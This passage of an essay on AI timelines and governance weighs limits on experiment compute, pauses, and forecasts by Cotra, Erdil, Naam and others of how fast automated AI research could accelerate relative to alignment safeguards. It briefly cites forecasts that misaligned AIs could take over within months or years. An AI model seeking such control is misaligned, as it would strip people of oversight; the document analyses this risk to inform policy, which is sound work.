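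### Limits on experiment compute

Greenblatt's formula implies that halving experiment compute slows software progress by 27%. That would delay a capability that needed two more years of software progress by about nine months. If half of overall progress comes from growing training compute, which the halving would not affect, the delay would be only about four months.

The formula may understate the effect. If a breakthrough pays off only at large scale, automated researchers with small experiment budgets could miss it altogether. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses this problem. The nine agents' disappointing result at production scale suggests that it could also affect alignment.

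An exemption for safety experiments would help to separate the two dates, and at safety research's current share of compute, it would use little compute. But it would give companies a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety research. Without an exemption, the limit would shorten the lag only if something other than compute was holding back alignment research.

The case for acting before AI automates research is that governments may have few other ways to slow progress afterwards. Forethought argues that an acceleration driven only by better algorithms would be faster and harder to govern than one that also needs new chips and factories. Limiting the compute available for experiments would still slow such an acceleration if experiments remained essential, but it would have much less effect if agents learned to manage with far fewer experiments, as *TasteVal* suggests they can at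 small scale.

### Pauses

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

A pause that ends when the safeguards are ready, rather than on a fixed date, delays T_C until after T_A if developers obey it. A compute limit can't guarantee that order. But the pause could last forever if alignment researchers needed the models it banned. Letting companies build slightly stronger models under tight containment, and continue only when each generation proved safe, would avoid that deadlock but add some risk.

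A pause by one company achieves less, because T_C depends on whichever developer reaches the dangerous capability first. If the leader stops for a year and the next company is four months behind, the capability arrives only four months later. The leader might also do less alignment research during the pause if it has less money and weaker models to study.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a discussion of these choices between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo argues that misaligned AIs will probably be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One argument in the debate is that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake. Both agree that the world needs a workable plan, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence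 (AI much more capable than people) requires a global treaty.

Erdil's position on timing is more convincing if alignment research needs strong models, because a later pause would give researchers better ones to study. An early pause is better for slow theoretical work that people can do without strong models. Waiting is also risky if progress is accelerating, since a company might build a dangerous model within months of building one that is useful to study.

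A pause does harm even if it gives safeguards time to arrive. Conversable Economist points out that AI-based research might give people now alive several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than economic growth. A year's pause could postpone such treatments by up to a year, and some people would die in the meantime. That is a strong reason not to pause for longer than alignment research can use, but a weak reason to risk a catastrophe that would end the research altogether.

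### Cotra's extrapolation

How urgent this is depends on T_C, and forecasts of T_C differ by more than a decade. Much of the disagreement is about which input will limit progress.

Cotra published the most dramatic extrapolation on 6 November, the day after METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Häggström (2026) quotes its central steps in *Crunch time is now more than ever*. About a year's worth of progress took AI from modestly speeding up research to making overall progress nearly twice as fast. At the new pace, the same amount of progress takes six months. If that doubles the pace again, the next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks. If the pattern continued, these periods would add up to a year, after which progress would be infinitely fast.

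Cotra calls this naive and expects software to reach some limit of efficiency first, but thinks the limit is very far away. The crucial assumption is that every doubling of the pace takes the same amount of progress. If each one instead takes q times as much progress as the last, the total time is

6/(1 − q/2) months, for q below 2

| q | Time until progress becomes infinitely fast |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year |
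| 1.5 | 2 years |
| 1.8 | 5 years |
| 2 or more | Never |

At q = 2, each doubling takes six months, so progress still accelerates greatly but never becomes infinite. METR observed only one doubling, and determining q takes at least two.

A bottleneck in experiment compute would raise q. With a fixed number of chips and the equal exponents that Cotra uses for labour and compute, each doubling of the pace of software progress needs four times as much research labour, and five doublings need about a thousand times as much. If labour and compute are complements, the pace also has a ceiling. At one of the plausible values from the dispute over experiment compute, that ceiling was 7.6 times the starting pace, or fewer than three doublings.

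People who find the argument persuasive still make different forecasts. Häggström also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research and puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to surpass human AI researchers sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows it down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. In August, their co-author Kokotajlo had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

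Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Even after AI research is automated, matching the best experts in nearly every field could require data that developers have to collect outside AI research. Forecasters with long timelines often expect this to be the bottleneck, and a faster pace at Anthropic is little evidence about whether they are right. The objection seems fair, although models that are excellent at AI research might find ways to learn from less data.

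### Erdil's and Naam's slower forecasts

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The heading of an April 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put artificial general intelligence another three decades away. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but his expected date has probably moved much closer.

Erdil questions how much AI can achieve with a fixed stock of compute and a roughly fixed amount of data that AI didn't generate. An intelligence explosion would require better AIs to keep finding more efficient ways to use those resources, for many orders of magnitude, before the gains ran out. Erdil puts the chance of this within three years at 10–20% and thinks the evidence doesn't support a much higher estimate. According to Patel, Erdil puts the probability that AIs surpass every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo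 puts it at over 50%.

Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to solve the data problem themselves, by making AI learn much more from each piece of experience. So the two mostly disagree about whether more thinking can replace enough compute and data, which Erdil doubts. The evidence on text partly supports Kokotajlo, since better training methods cut the data needed about fivefold in small experiments, but nobody has shown savings of many orders of magnitude.

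Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Both predictions concern learning outside AI research, so if AI meets them easily, a bottleneck in outside data will look less likely.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030, after previously expecting it to take at least most of a decade, partly because of rapid progress in fields with checkable answers. Patel therefore relies more than Erdil on the assumption that AI research is checkable enough for the same methods to work there.

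Ramez Naam (2026) is sceptical for a different reason. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources. In this account no single input is the bottleneck, because research as a whole needs more and more inputs.

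Naam estimates the loop's strength at 10–20%. If that means each improvement leads to another 10–20% as large, a gain of 1 unit would lead to another 0.1 to 0.2, then to progressively smaller gains, for a total of 1.11 to 1.25. AI would amplify progress that came from extra chips and people, but progress would slow if those stopped growing.

Naam wrote in September, when there was less evidence of acceleration. METR's November report seriously challenges the claim that the data show no runaway acceleration. If AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, as Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures, the same arithmetic would put the loop's strength at about 40%. The loop would still have to become two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. If experiment compute plays a larger role, as Tadepalli argues, the estimate would be closer to Naam's.

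### What the forecasts mean for the lag

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI would change the physical world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect general intelligence soon but think it will take a long time to transform the real world. They would expect fields such as batteries and robotics to speed up only modestly even if AI automated all the intellectual work, because experiments, materials and factories would still take time.

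Slow progress in robotics or manufacturing would delay dangers that depend on new physical technology, but it would do little to delay hacking. It therefore isn't enough to conclude that there is plenty of time. Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, and the first dangerous capability could arrive many years earlier.

If Cotra's extrapolation is right, even an efficient alignment team would struggle to keep safeguards up to date. Suppose the team needs six months to test safeguards for a new generation of models. If it starts with the models available six months from now, it will finish a year from now, just as the extrapolated pace becomes infinite. Unless the safeguards also worked on far stronger models, they would be out of date by the time testing ended, and slowing capabilities would help more than hiring more testers.

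If AI progress is slower, verification methods and scientific understanding have more time to improve. If Naam is right that progress needs exponentially growing resources, limits on chips or spending would also reliably provide more time. If Kokotajlo is right, such limits would have to start soon, because AI that used compute far more efficiently could reach dangerous capabilities with the chips companies already have.
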